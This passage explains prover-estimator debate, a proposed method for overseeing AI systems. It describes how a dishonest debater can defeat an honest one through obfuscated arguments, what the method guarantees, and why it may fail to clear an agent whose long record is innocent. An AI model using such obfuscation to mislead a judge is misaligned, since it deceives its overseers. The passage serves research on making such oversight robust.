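Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution to the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2025. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, describes the difficulty they wanted to remove as an imbalance of effort, in which a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little effort but leaves the honest one with a far harder problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters can't avoid this by writing everything out, because an AI system may reach a conclusion in a fairly short computation even when the version a person could check is too long for the system to produce.

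In prover-estimator debate, the prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that would support it. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to say which is false. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the two repeat the procedure on that claim until they reach a claim the judge can check.

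In the example of the large number, the estimator could say that each of the two statements about its factors might well be false, which would leave the prover's conclusion with little support. To gain from a challenge, the prover would have to know which statement was true, which is the same hard problem the honest debater faced before. A prover that doesn't know where its own argument fails therefore can no longer benefit when its opponent doesn't know either.

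The result guarantees that whatever a dishonest prover does, there is an estimator with comparable computing power whose estimates it can't reliably beat, so dishonesty brings no advantage. An honest prover can also win with comparable computation, but only if its argument is stable, meaning roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. If no stable argument exists, a true claim may fail to convince the judge, but the protection against false claims remains. The result assumes that the debaters have settled into their best strategies and that the judge is right about the smallest claims. It doesn't show that training will produce such debaters.

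The argument based on the clock is stable because being slightly less sure that the housekeeper told the truth only slightly weakens the judge's case against the guest. An argument that needs all of its many steps to be right is not stable. If it has 200 independent steps and the judge's confidence in each falls from 100% to 99%, support for the conclusion falls to about 13% ($0.99^{200}$).

The claim that a long record contains nothing harmful can easily take this form, because it is true only if every step is harmless. An honest prover might then be unable to clear an innocent agent, unless the prover could find an argument that depends on fewer steps.
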